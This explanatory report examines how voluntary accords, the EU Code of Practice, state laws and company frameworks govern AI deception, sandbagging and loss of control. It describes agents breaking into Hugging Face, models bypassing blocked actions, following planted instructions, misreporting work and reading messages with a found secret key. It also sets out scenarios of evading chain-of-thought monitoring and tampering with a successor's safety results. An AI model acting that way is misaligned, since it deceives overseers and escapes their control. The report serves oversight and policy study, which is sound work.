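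This objection goes a little too far. As quoted by The Western Journal, the Accord also states that the companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it. The former official's broader complaint is more persuasive. By law, the agreements that CFIUS negotiates with companies must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The Accord leaves others to create those conditions. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, similarly told the BBC that the Accord lets companies define safety on their own terms and sets no consequences for breaking it.

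The December dates partly address the complaint about verification. By January 2027, it should be possible to find out whether each of the six companies has hired an auditor. Judging the quality of the audits will be much harder unless the companies publish the results, which the Accord does not require.

The Accord also commits its signatories to less than some of them had recently offered. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had pledged earlier in September to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for regulating every American frontier developer and slowing development. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, noted that the Accord does not mention the pace of development.

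The signatories promise to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this cooperation may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A statute that required every developer to meet the same standard would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would not have to agree on the standard among themselves.

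### Whether promises prepared the ground for law or delayed it

Supporters of voluntary promises can point out that much of what companies promised later became law. The Seoul signatories, for example, promised to publish safety frameworks, and California's legislature built SB 53 on that practice. Wang and colleagues, despite their criticisms, accept that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches. This matters for deception, because a legislature that prescribed a sandbagging test in 2023 might well have chosen one that no longer works.

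Rosenbacke and colleagues argue this from history. They examined fifty older control mechanisms, from football referees to automatic trading halts on stock exchanges, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. Banking supervision, for example, began as an agreement among the banks and became binding only later. On this view, a developer should first publish who can stop a model, and contracts and laws can follow.

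The examples are less convincing as a forecast because they include only mechanisms that lasted long enough for people to remember them. A fair test would also count the voluntary schemes that companies adopted and then abandoned, or that never led to anything stricter. Rosenbacke and colleagues do say clearly that publication is only a start.

Critics argue that promises delay regulation by making it look unnecessary. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company seem to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Marcus reads the Accord as an agreement "not to be regulated". Its text gives him some support, since it says only that "over time" it "may make sense" to turn the four layers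 into law.

It is hard to show that any promise delayed a particular law. About two and a half years passed between the first White House commitments and the date SB 53 took effect, but Congress might have been just as slow without them. So far the Accord does not seem to have stopped legislation. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act were still revising their bill in late November, and Crowell & Moring find many of the Accord's principles in it. If the Accord does cause delay, it will most likely be because opponents of the bill cite it as proof that companies are already dealing with the problem.

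Illinois passed its requirement for annual independent audits in July 2026, nearly three months before the Accord. The Accord may still bring audits forward, because its six signatories have agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026 and Illinois will not require audits until January 2028. If the signatories hire auditors on time, Illinois regulators will have about a year of others' experience to learn from before the state's requirement takes effect.

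The promise to stop is the one least reflected in law. SB 53 does not prohibit the release of a dangerous model, and New York's legislature removed such a prohibition from the RAISE Act. In California, the promise can still become binding indirectly if a large frontier developer writes it into its safety framework, but the developer can avoid this by leaving the promise out or wording it vaguely.

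## Writing a safety framework that covers deception and loss of control

A safety framework could make precise commitments about deception. For example, a company might promise that no employee will run a model with internet access if the model can hide its plans from the software that monitors it. Few published frameworks are this precise, partly because researchers have no agreed way to measure deception. In comments on a proposal for governing frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) listed metrics for loss of control among the tools that such rules rely on but that "do not yet exist".

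### What the Code requires

Commitment 1 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires Signatories to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework for keeping the systemic risks from their models acceptable. The framework must describe *trigger points*, the points in a model's lifecycle when the company runs quick, often automated tests in addition to the full assessment required before release. The company chooses the trigger points and must justify them. For instance, it could test each time it doubles the training compute and again before its own engineers use the model. Early tests are important for loss of control because an agent can do damage inside a company long before the public has access to it.

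The framework must also contain *risk tiers*, which are levels of danger for a particular risk, and criteria for deciding when a risk is acceptable. For each tier, the company outlines the safeguards it would need. It also forecasts when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the company must explain its assumptions.

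Forecasts give a company time to prepare. If it expects that by the middle of next year it will have a model that can evade its monitoring, it knows roughly how long it has to build a better monitor. A forecast could also help to expose sandbagging, because a score far below the predicted one would give the developer a reason to check whether the model had underperformed deliberately. But the duty to forecast applies only to risks for which the company has defined tiers, so a company that has defined none for manipulation doesn't have to forecast that risk.

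The Code requires every Signatory to assess loss of control, even if the company considers it irrelevant to its models. Kodama and Chen list the other three risks that every Signatory must assess as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for other systemic risks, and write scenarios for every systemic risk it identifies. A scenario for loss of control might describe an agent that alters the safety results of the model due to replace it. The company decides how much of each risk to accept, subject to the AI Office's view of whether its framework is adequate.

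The company has to finalise its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the compute threshold, and at least two weeks before releasing that model. It must give the AI Office access to the unredacted text within five business days of finalising the framework or any update to it.

Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months after a model's release, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think that the framework has become inadequate or that they are failing to follow it. The Code's examples of such grounds include a near miss involving a similar model, if it suggests that the company's own models pose unacceptable risks. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the Code may therefore have required Google and Anthropic to reassess their frameworks too, if their own agents were similar enough that they were likely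 to do the same.

In a reassessment, the company considers how it expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. It also records any time it departed from the framework and why. If it changes the framework, it adds a changelog that explains how and why.

### What the state laws require

Under California's SB 53, a large developer's framework must cover ten topics, many of them similar to the Code's, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights. The topic closest to deception is internal use, where the developer must describe how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

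SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach to each topic but lets them choose that approach. For internal use, one company might describe its access controls in a paragraph, while another might list the tests a model has to pass before engineers can use it. The law doesn't clearly favour either.

SB 53 binds large developers to their own frameworks, so the wording matters. If a company promises that a person will review every flagged action within 24 hours of its monitoring software flagging it, and the reviewers fall a week behind, the company has broken its framework and California can seek a fine. If the company had promised "appropriate" review, the state would first have to show that a week's delay was inappropriate. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

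New York's RAISE Act goes further on frameworks mainly by requiring more detail, according to Kodama and Chen, while Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual audit. More detail would make it easier to tell when a developer has broken its framework, and an audit makes someone outside the company responsible for checking.

A developer can try to satisfy the Code and SB 53 with one document. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) shows what such a document might look like for an imaginary company. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, cautions that the template may not fully comply with either text, and does not consider it state of the art. The Code requires Signatories to meet the state of the art, so a company that copied the template would risk not complying.

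### Which company documents the law can enforce

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a well-known safety policy and separate documents for legal compliance. The second version of OpenAI's policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from April 2025. On 28 May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the Code. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

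By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's Astra model had come close to the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. The safety posts OpenAI listed between 7 October and 9 November 2026 did not include a new version of the framework.

Anthropic's policy has changed more often. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was the fifth version that year. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and says its "separate compliance frameworks" meet the requirements of laws such as SB 53.

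This separation could prevent California from fining a company for breaking a promise that appears only in its best-known safety policy. If OpenAI broke a promise that appeared only in the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that SB 53 never made that promise binding. Anthropic could make the same argument about its Responsible Scaling Policy. A court might disagree, particularly in OpenAI's case, because the Frontier Governance Framework states that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices".

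Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework to version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. xAI published a new framework on 30 June 2026, replacing one from December 2025. Meta published its first framework in February 2025.

### Whether deception is a tracked risk

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats deception mostly as a subject for research. Its three "Tracked Categories" are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Sandbagging, autonomous replication and bypassing safeguards are in the less demanding "Research Categories", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. These categories cover emerging risks that OpenAI does not yet understand well or lacks good tests for.

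The Decoder also lists five criteria that OpenAI uses to decide whether a capability is relevant, one of which is that the danger must be measurable. As models get better at misleading their testers, deception becomes harder to measure, so the case for tracking it looks weaker under this criterion.

The newer Frontier Governance Framework gives deception a larger role. OpenAI defines three tiers for loss of control, based on how independently a model can work, how well it can deceive, and whether it could take unauthorised action. Several of the definitions refer to a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it generates before its answer.

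| Tier | Ability to work | Ability to deceive | One of OpenAI's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks with several steps, but below expert level | Deceives in narrow tests with heavy prompting | Underperforms subtly when instructed to |
| 2 | Roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades several kinds of evaluation, including chain-of-thought monitoring | Inserts hidden flaws in software that survive expert review |
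| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control | Acquires resources despite active countermeasures |

OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the risks related to AI self-improvement. The tiers combine two abilities that may not develop together. A model might be able to evade chain-of-thought monitoring but still do worse than an expert on long projects. The document doesn't specify whether such a model would belong in Tier 1 or Tier 2. The cautious reading would be Tier 2, since a developer should want stronger safeguards as soon as its monitoring stops working.

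A system reaches Anthropic's threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate capacity for "goal-directed operation and subterfuge". It must also be plausible that the system could commit sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely.

Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first to models used widely inside AI companies. Such a model could manipulate how the company trains its successors, or tamper with the evidence that staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. The threshold therefore depends partly on what the company lets a model do, so Anthropic could keep a capable model below it by restricting the model's access. OpenAI's tiers depend only on the model's abilities.

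Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also covers misalignment. It defines "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model may pose severe risks. An April 2026 update added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, reaching a tracked level triggers assessment and safeguards before the risk becomes critical. The update also merged misalignment with the risks of automating machine-learning research. The two overlap because a model doing research inside an AI company would have unusually good opportunities to interfere with the company's other models.

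In the version before that, Google DeepMind treated misalignment much more tentatively. It aimed to detect when a model reached levels of instrumental reasoning ability (roughly, working out what steps would serve a goal) at which it might undermine human control. But it described these levels as exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and did not connect them to explicit criteria for acceptable risk, so a model could have reached one without the framework requiring any particular decision about its release.

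xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) includes loss of control and harmful manipulation among its risk domains. Meta's first framework concentrated on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, and did not treat loss of control as a separate risk. As a non-signatory, Meta need not adopt the Code's four risks as such, but since January 2026 SB 53 has required it to address models that evade their developer's control.

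The Code seems to have changed what companies write about manipulation. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this the big change he was "definitely not okay with". In May 2026 OpenAI listed harmful manipulation as a systemic risk in a document it wrote partly to satisfy the Code. xAI's December 2025 framework, written to comply with SB 53, had two broad categories, malicious use and loss of control. Its June 2026 successor cites the Code and has a separate domain for manipulation.

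OpenAI's new commitment on manipulation is limited, however. The Frontier Governance Framework describes no tiers for it, and OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better response than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for influence campaigns, which depend on how people use a model over time, but it works less well for a model that is unusually good at manipulating the staff who test it.

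### What result would cross a threshold

The clearest measurement came from xAI, which published a policy in August 2025 of releasing a system only if its dishonesty rate was "less than 1 out of 2" on a test called MASK. The test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A model could be honest on nearly every MASK question and still hide one serious act of sabotage.

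A week after publishing the policy, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent. According to the LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI did not directly acknowledge that this exceeded its limit. In the model's documentation, xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. It also argued that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4.

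SB 53 had not taken effect at the time. If a large developer did the same thing today with a limit in its SB 53 framework, California would have a fairly simple case against it. xAI had published both the limit and the result, which is the only reason the critics could show that it had missed its target.

Anthropic has taken nearly the opposite approach. Its policy states that the company "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It plans to weigh several kinds of evidence and explain its reasoning. This avoids relying on one poor test, but outsiders can't say in advance what result would count as crossing a threshold.

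OpenAI is somewhere between the two. Before releasing a model, it runs automated evaluations with preset threshold scores that may indicate a new tier. Staff then weigh the results alongside other evidence, such as expert testing, and make what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment". The public framework does not give the threshold scores for loss of control.

Most of OpenAI's evidence would concern what a model can do, which is easier to test than what it tends to do. For example, a tester can instruct a model to hide a flaw in software and see whether expert reviewers find it. If they miss it, the model is able to hide flaws, even if it never does so without instructions. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, since the model might have failed on purpose. OpenAI partly allows for this by treating the ability it measures in a single round of testing as a minimum. It has also sometimes treated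 a model as having crossed a threshold because staff could not rule out that it had.

The Hugging Face breach showed how much room for disagreement such thresholds leave. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that some experts thought the agents involved might have reached a risk category in which OpenAI's policies required it to act. Outsiders with the same evidence would disagree less if the thresholds were precise.

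### What safeguards follow

Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the company doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risks are above acceptable levels until it has added enough safeguards. The Code requires an outline of the safeguards for each tier. The framework lists security measures, such as running models in restricted environments, but does not link a particular safeguard to each loss-of-control tier. This document is only the public summary, so the outline may be in the fuller text available to the AI Office.

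The Preparedness Framework is more explicit about how a developer could argue that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm. It lists several claims the developer could try to establish, each of which needs different evidence.

One claim is that the model lacks the autonomous capability to carry out a severely harmful plan from start to finish, even if it had one. A developer would support this claim with capability tests, so sandbagging could make it look stronger than it is. The claim also gets harder to defend as agents improve. OpenAI could hardly have made it about cyberattacks for the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

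Under *value alignment*, the developer argues that the model applies human values in unfamiliar situations without instructions, and therefore avoids severe harm. *Instruction alignment* is the narrower claim that the model reliably does what its users and developer tell it, including in unfamiliar situations, so it would cause severe harm only if someone instructed it to. Other safeguards would then have to stop people from giving such instructions.

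Both alignment claims need evidence that the model rarely deceives or schemes, and evaluation awareness weakens that evidence. The developer would need tests realistic enough that the model doesn't recognise them as tests, or evidence that doesn't depend on the model's visible behaviour.

The remaining claim is *reliable oversight*, under which the model acts autonomously only where people or software can detect and stop dangerous actions. This claim could hold even if the model's aims were bad, but the monitoring has to work when the model is trying to evade it. OpenAI defines Tier 2 partly by the ability to evade chain-of-thought monitoring, so the claim becomes harder to support as a model becomes more dangerous. A developer would then need to use other forms of monitoring or give the model less freedom to act.

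Stelling and colleagues describe the same basic strategies in *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. A developer can argue that a model lacks the ability to cause harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. Combining these arguments helps only if they don't share a weakness. If a developer relied on tests that the model could recognise to show both weak capabilities and good values, a single act of sandbagging could undermine both arguments.

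*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, found the framework's suggested safeguards against misalignment inadequate. It objected that OpenAI did not specify how much assurance the safeguards had to provide and required them only at a high level of cyber capability. On this reading, a model that was skilled at deceiving its developer but poor at hacking would not need them. The critique still found the 2025 version clearer than the previous one, partly because the new version addressed misaligned models that OpenAI used internally.

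OpenAI has since placed more emphasis on safeguards before release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it wrote that the Hugging Face incident and early results for Astra had made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. Constantin put the compute overhead of its new monitoring at about 20 per cent. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described containing models in isolated environments during research, then testing their alignment and monitoring them closely during internal use. These steps address deception more directly than the old cyber trigger did. They would bind OpenAI more firmly if it included them in its SB 53 framework.

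Anthropic responds to its misalignment threshold mainly by explaining the risk. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report that describes what its models can do, how they tend to behave and how it monitors them. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed publicly.

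The policy separates these plans from Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage with irreversible consequences. The argument might rest at first on the systems' limited capabilities, but later it would probably need restrictions on the models' access, code review, monitoring, and evidence that the models lack a tendency to deceive. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but won't guarantee it, because models "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

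Anthropic's requirements become stricter if AI can replace its researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress. The company then plans to keep logs of all critical development work, search them for concerning behaviour by people or AI systems, and examine models' internal computations as part of its alignment assessments. For this stage, it also recommends that analysts consider whether the evidence about AI systems' safety is reliable, because those systems may have produced much of it themselves. None of the other frameworks described here addresses this problem as directly.

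Earlier versions of the policy were firmer about consequences. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the original policy required safeguards for each capability level. Version 3.0 (February 2026) replaced much of this with goals and reports, and dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause if its safeguards fell short. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle.

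| Company and framework | Treatment of deception | What would cross a threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Part of three loss-of-control tiers, largely exploratory | Test scores and a broader judgment about the model's abilities | No deployment until the remaining risk is acceptable |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025, under revision) | Sandbagging is a Research Category | No threshold for deception itself | Safeguards against misalignment, if cyber capability is high |
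| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | A plausible risk of sabotage with irreversible effects | Analysis in Risk Reports; no guarantee of meeting the industry standard |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Misalignment, merged with automated research | Tracked and critical capability levels | An approach to safeguards for each type of risk |
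| xAI (June 2026) | Loss of control and manipulation are risk domains | The August 2025 policy set a 50 per cent limit on the MASK test | Under the 2025 policy, release only below the limit |
| Meta, first framework (February 2025) | No separate category | None for deception | None specific to deception |

### How an outside study graded the frameworks

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues, of the French non-profit SaferAI, graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

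The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks on each criterion. This suggests that companies could improve a lot by copying each other. It also means that nearly half of what the researchers were looking for appeared in none of the frameworks.

| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
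|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Governance had the largest gap between the two scores. Companies can borrow many governance practices from other industries, such as appointing a senior risk officer or giving internal auditors a role, yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Risk analysis had the lowest combined score, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that it may depend on methods researchers are still developing. Those methods would include reliable tests for deception.

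Most companies scored close to zero on finding risks they had not already identified. This is a serious weakness when dealing with deceptive models, because a test for known forms of sandbagging may miss a new one. The researchers also found safeguards against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped". Companies typically described research they hoped to do, without committing to particular safeguards.

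Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Under the study's preferred approach, a company first states the greatest risk it will accept, in terms of probability and severity. It then pairs a measurement of danger with a measurement of how well its safeguards work. For example, if a model could hide a planted flaw from reviewers in 10 per cent of trials, the company might require a monitor that caught 99 per cent of such flaws, and pause if it could not build one. These numbers are invented, and good ones would be hard to choose, but outsiders could at least check whether the company had followed the rule.

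These scores measure written commitments, as the researchers acknowledge, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The study checks whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, and some of the scoring is subjective. The benchmark comes from a risk management proposal that some of the same researchers helped write, so a low score partly shows that a company chose a different approach.

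The grades are also partly out of date, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all issued new frameworks in 2026, after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers might earn it some credit that its 2025 policy did not. Anthropic could gain points for its Risk Reports and lose some for making fewer firm commitments.

### Vague promises and outdated rules

Critics of making companies' own frameworks binding argue that it rewards vague writing, because vague commitments are harder to violate. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major decisions like pausing development. They also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. Under SB 53, a developer's lawyer would have good reason to recommend vague wording.

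xAI set a specific numerical limit for dishonesty on MASK and drew criticism for exceeding it. A promise to keep dishonesty "acceptably low" would have been much harder to fault. If specific promises bring fines as well as bad publicity, companies may make fewer of them.

It is less clear that SB 53 has had this effect. Stelling and colleagues found plenty of vague language before the law applied. Anthropic made its policy more flexible less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but gave a different reason, arguing that a careful developer that paused alone might let less careful competitors set the pace. OpenAI's SB 53 framework covers loss of control in more detail than the company's earlier policy did, although OpenAI wrote it partly for the Code.

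The main argument for flexibility is that detailed rules could soon become outdated. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, argues that lawmakers who act too early may entrench policies that don't work, but that waiting may leave the public unprotected from serious risks. The report supports SB 53's approach of letting companies design their own risk management while giving government bodies the means to verify their claims.

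The MASK limit also supports this argument. If California had written it into law in 2025, every large developer might now be improving its score on a test that critics considered nearly irrelevant to catastrophic misalignment. A statute takes much longer to change than a company policy. Fixing a test in law would be especially risky for deception, because developers could train models to pass the test without making them more honest elsewhere.

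But this is an argument against putting particular tests and numbers into law, not against requiring companies to include them in their frameworks. A law could require each developer to name a test for deception, the result that would trigger action and the action it would take, while letting the developer update all three. The Code's requirements for tiers, safeguards and changelogs already come fairly close to this. The public would also need to see enough of the framework to notice when a company weakened it.

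Flexible rules also depend on someone being able to check companies' claims. Ziosi and her co-authors accept that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, and treat the right level of detail in frameworks as something the state still has to decide. New York will provide a useful comparison from January 2027. If its demand for more detail leads companies to publish measurable limits on deception, California could ask for the same. If companies respond with longer but equally vague documents, legislators will have a stronger reason to specify what a threshold must contain.

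## Testing a model for deception and loss of control

A threshold for deception is useful only if a test can show whether a model has reached it. The Code sets standards for these tests, including how long testers should have, while SB 53 leaves the tests to the developer. Under either approach, evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it may be in a test, can distort the results. In some recent tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model wrote about half the time that it might be in a test.

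### From a list of risks to an estimate

Under Commitment 2 of the European Commission's Code, a Signatory starts by listing the risks its model might pose. It draws on general research, what it knows about similar models, reports of incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office. It then considers the nature of each risk, including how fast the harm could happen and whether it is reversible, and decides which risks are systemic.

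The company then decides how many scenarios to write for each risk and how detailed to make them, as long as both are "appropriate". In a deception scenario, for example, a coding agent might falsely report that it checked a new monitoring tool, leading engineers to rely on a monitor that doesn't work. Testers can then measure how often the agent claims to have done checks that it skipped.

Commitment 3 covers the analysis. The company gathers background information, for example by interviewing experts or checking training data for signs of tampering. It evaluates the model, traces how the model's behaviour could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. Under the Code, the estimate can be a number or a word like "moderate". Nobody has good data on how often severe cases of loss of control occur, so a word may reflect the evidence better than a percentage there.

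The evaluations must include open-ended testing, in which testers look for behaviour they did not expect. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded had almost no process for this. The Code also suggests using "model organisms", models that researchers train to have a particular flaw. If researchers train a model to sandbag and their test misses it, they learn something about how often the test might miss sandbagging in other models.

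Monitoring continues after release. The Code's examples include user feedback, rewards for people who report flaws, and checks on reasoning text that outsiders can't see. If the company runs its own products on the model, it has to monitor the model there too. Monitoring real use helps detect deception because the company doesn't have to make an artificial test convincing to the model.

The Code's quality standards apply only to the full assessment before release, which the company repeats after certain later changes, and not to the quick tests at trigger points. A company's engineers could therefore use a model for months before anyone tested it to those standards.

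### Capabilities, tendencies and circumstances

Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists possible sources of systemic risk and separates what a model can do from what it tends to do. The capabilities include deceiving people, planning over long periods, evading human oversight and recognising when it is being evaluated. The tendencies, which the Code calls "propensities", include misalignment with human intent, using capabilities to deceive, resisting changes to its goals and "colluding" with other AI systems. They also include "lawlessness", or acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in a similar position would have.

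The appendix also lists circumstances that affect risk, such as which tools the model can use and how closely people oversee it. For example, a model that often lies about finishing its work is a nuisance in a chat but could be dangerous if it maintained the software that monitors other models.

Instructing a model to deceive shows only whether it can do so. To find out whether it tends to deceive, testers have to give it an opportunity and perhaps a reason, without telling it what to do. These tests are especially vulnerable to evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested and may change its behavior.

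The Code does not require a separate test for every item on the list. A Signatory could consider collusion, conclude that its model poses little risk of it, and not test for it. Before July 2026 that might have seemed reasonable for most models. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began developing tests of whether agents with separate tasks find each other and coordinate.

### What makes a test good enough

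Appendix 3 requires evaluations to have three qualities. *Internal validity* means the result is accurate within the test. To achieve this, the Code suggests using large samples, repeating runs under different conditions and keeping test questions out of the training data. *External validity* means the result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test. *Reproducibility* means other researchers can get consistent results with the same methods.

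External validity is the hardest to achieve when testing for deception. A developer might accurately measure how often a model lies in a simulated office and still have little idea how often it would lie in a real one. The Code suggests documenting how the test environment differs from the real world, which helps readers judge the result but does not remove the difference.

The appendix also covers *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show its full ability. Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques that minimise both deception during tests and under-elicitation, where testers see less than the model can do because, for instance, they gave it the wrong tools. The suggested techniques include giving the model more computing power while it answers, improving its tools and prompts, and fine-tuning it.

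Elicitation must also meet two minimum standards. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and they must test it under conditions that match how the company expects people to use it. The first standard suits risks like cyberattacks, where testers can ask what a criminal group could achieve. It is less helpful for loss of control, where there may be no human attacker to match, so the second standard matters more there. For example, a test made up of short questions is not enough if customers will let the model work for hours on a company's code.

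A duty to "minimise" requires the developer to make an effort but doesn't guarantee a result. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, which goes beyond accepted best practice. A Signatory therefore can't defend a weak sandbagging test just by showing that its competitors use the same one. But a Signatory that uses the best available test could still comply even if the test fails to detect a sandbagging model.

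The Code is more concrete about what evaluation teams need:

| Resource | What the Code asks for | Use in testing for deception |
|---|---|---|
| Access | As appropriate, the model's internal computations, its reasoning text and the version with the fewest safeguards | Testers can look for signs of deception beyond the final answer |
| Information | As appropriate, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), relevant training data and past results | Testers can check whether the model has seen similar tests |
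| Staff | Technical skill and knowledge of the risk, shown for example by a PhD or three years' relevant work | Testers are more likely to notice unusual behaviour |
| Time | At least 20 business days for most risks and methods | Testers can investigate strange results and repeat runs |
| Computing and engineering | Enough for long runs, repeat runs and fixing faults | Testers can rule out bugs as the reason for a low score |

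Independent evaluators should get adequate resources of the same kinds. However, a company can skip outside evaluation for a model that it considers "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One condition is that the new model scores no more than trivially higher than the old one on quick benchmarks, which is easier to meet if the new model sandbags. The company must also allow for measurement error and have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has increased, but it may have none if it hasn't noticed the sandbagging.

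SB 53 has no equivalent of Appendix 3, so large developers choose their own tests, although they must describe how they take existing standards and best practice into account. If a developer described a deception test of twenty questions, ran it as described and published an accurate summary, California would have trouble showing a violation, however poor the test was. Under the Code, the AI Office could object that the test fell short of the state of the art. SB 53 does at least let outside researchers read the description and criticise it.

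### How OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an unusually wide range of tests of whether the model deceives or breaks restrictions. OpenAI compared Astra with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly without the safeguards that apply in normal use.

| Test | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked action | Retrying or bypassing after an automated reviewer refused permission | 5% | 0% |
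| Warnings | Trying to get around a restriction such as an access error | 64% | 19% |
| Honeypot | Attacking a planted target outside the task during very hard cyber problems | 55.4% | 0% |
| Message board | Following improper instructions left on the board | 52% | 0% |
| Workplace tasks | Causing an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |

Two further tests measured whether the models misled users. In coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra, for example by claiming to have verified something it had not. When OpenAI withheld a search tool that a task needed, Sol failed to admit the problem about ten times as often as Astra.

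OpenAI built the blocked-action and warnings tests after Astra's training ended, so the model could not have learned the answers during training. It designed the honeypot test after the Hugging Face breach and says it did not create training exercises to target that test. These precautions are useful because training on a test can improve a model's score without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

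OpenAI also tried to predict how Astra would behave inside the company. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to AI models, kept the earlier part of each conversation, and had Astra and Sol each produce the next turn using simulated tools. Monitoring software flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's as seriously misaligned. In one flagged case, Astra found a secret access key while investigating duplicate notifications and used it to read messages without asking for permission.

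The simulation was fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked another model to pick the real record from a pair, the model chose the one with Astra's simulated turn 42.6 per cent of the time. A rate of 50 per cent would have meant it could not tell them apart.

OpenAI concluded that Astra was better aligned than Sol and released Astra with monitoring for misaligned behaviour. Six days later, it expanded the system card's discussion of limitations to stress that a model that shows no failures in a test may still fail elsewhere.

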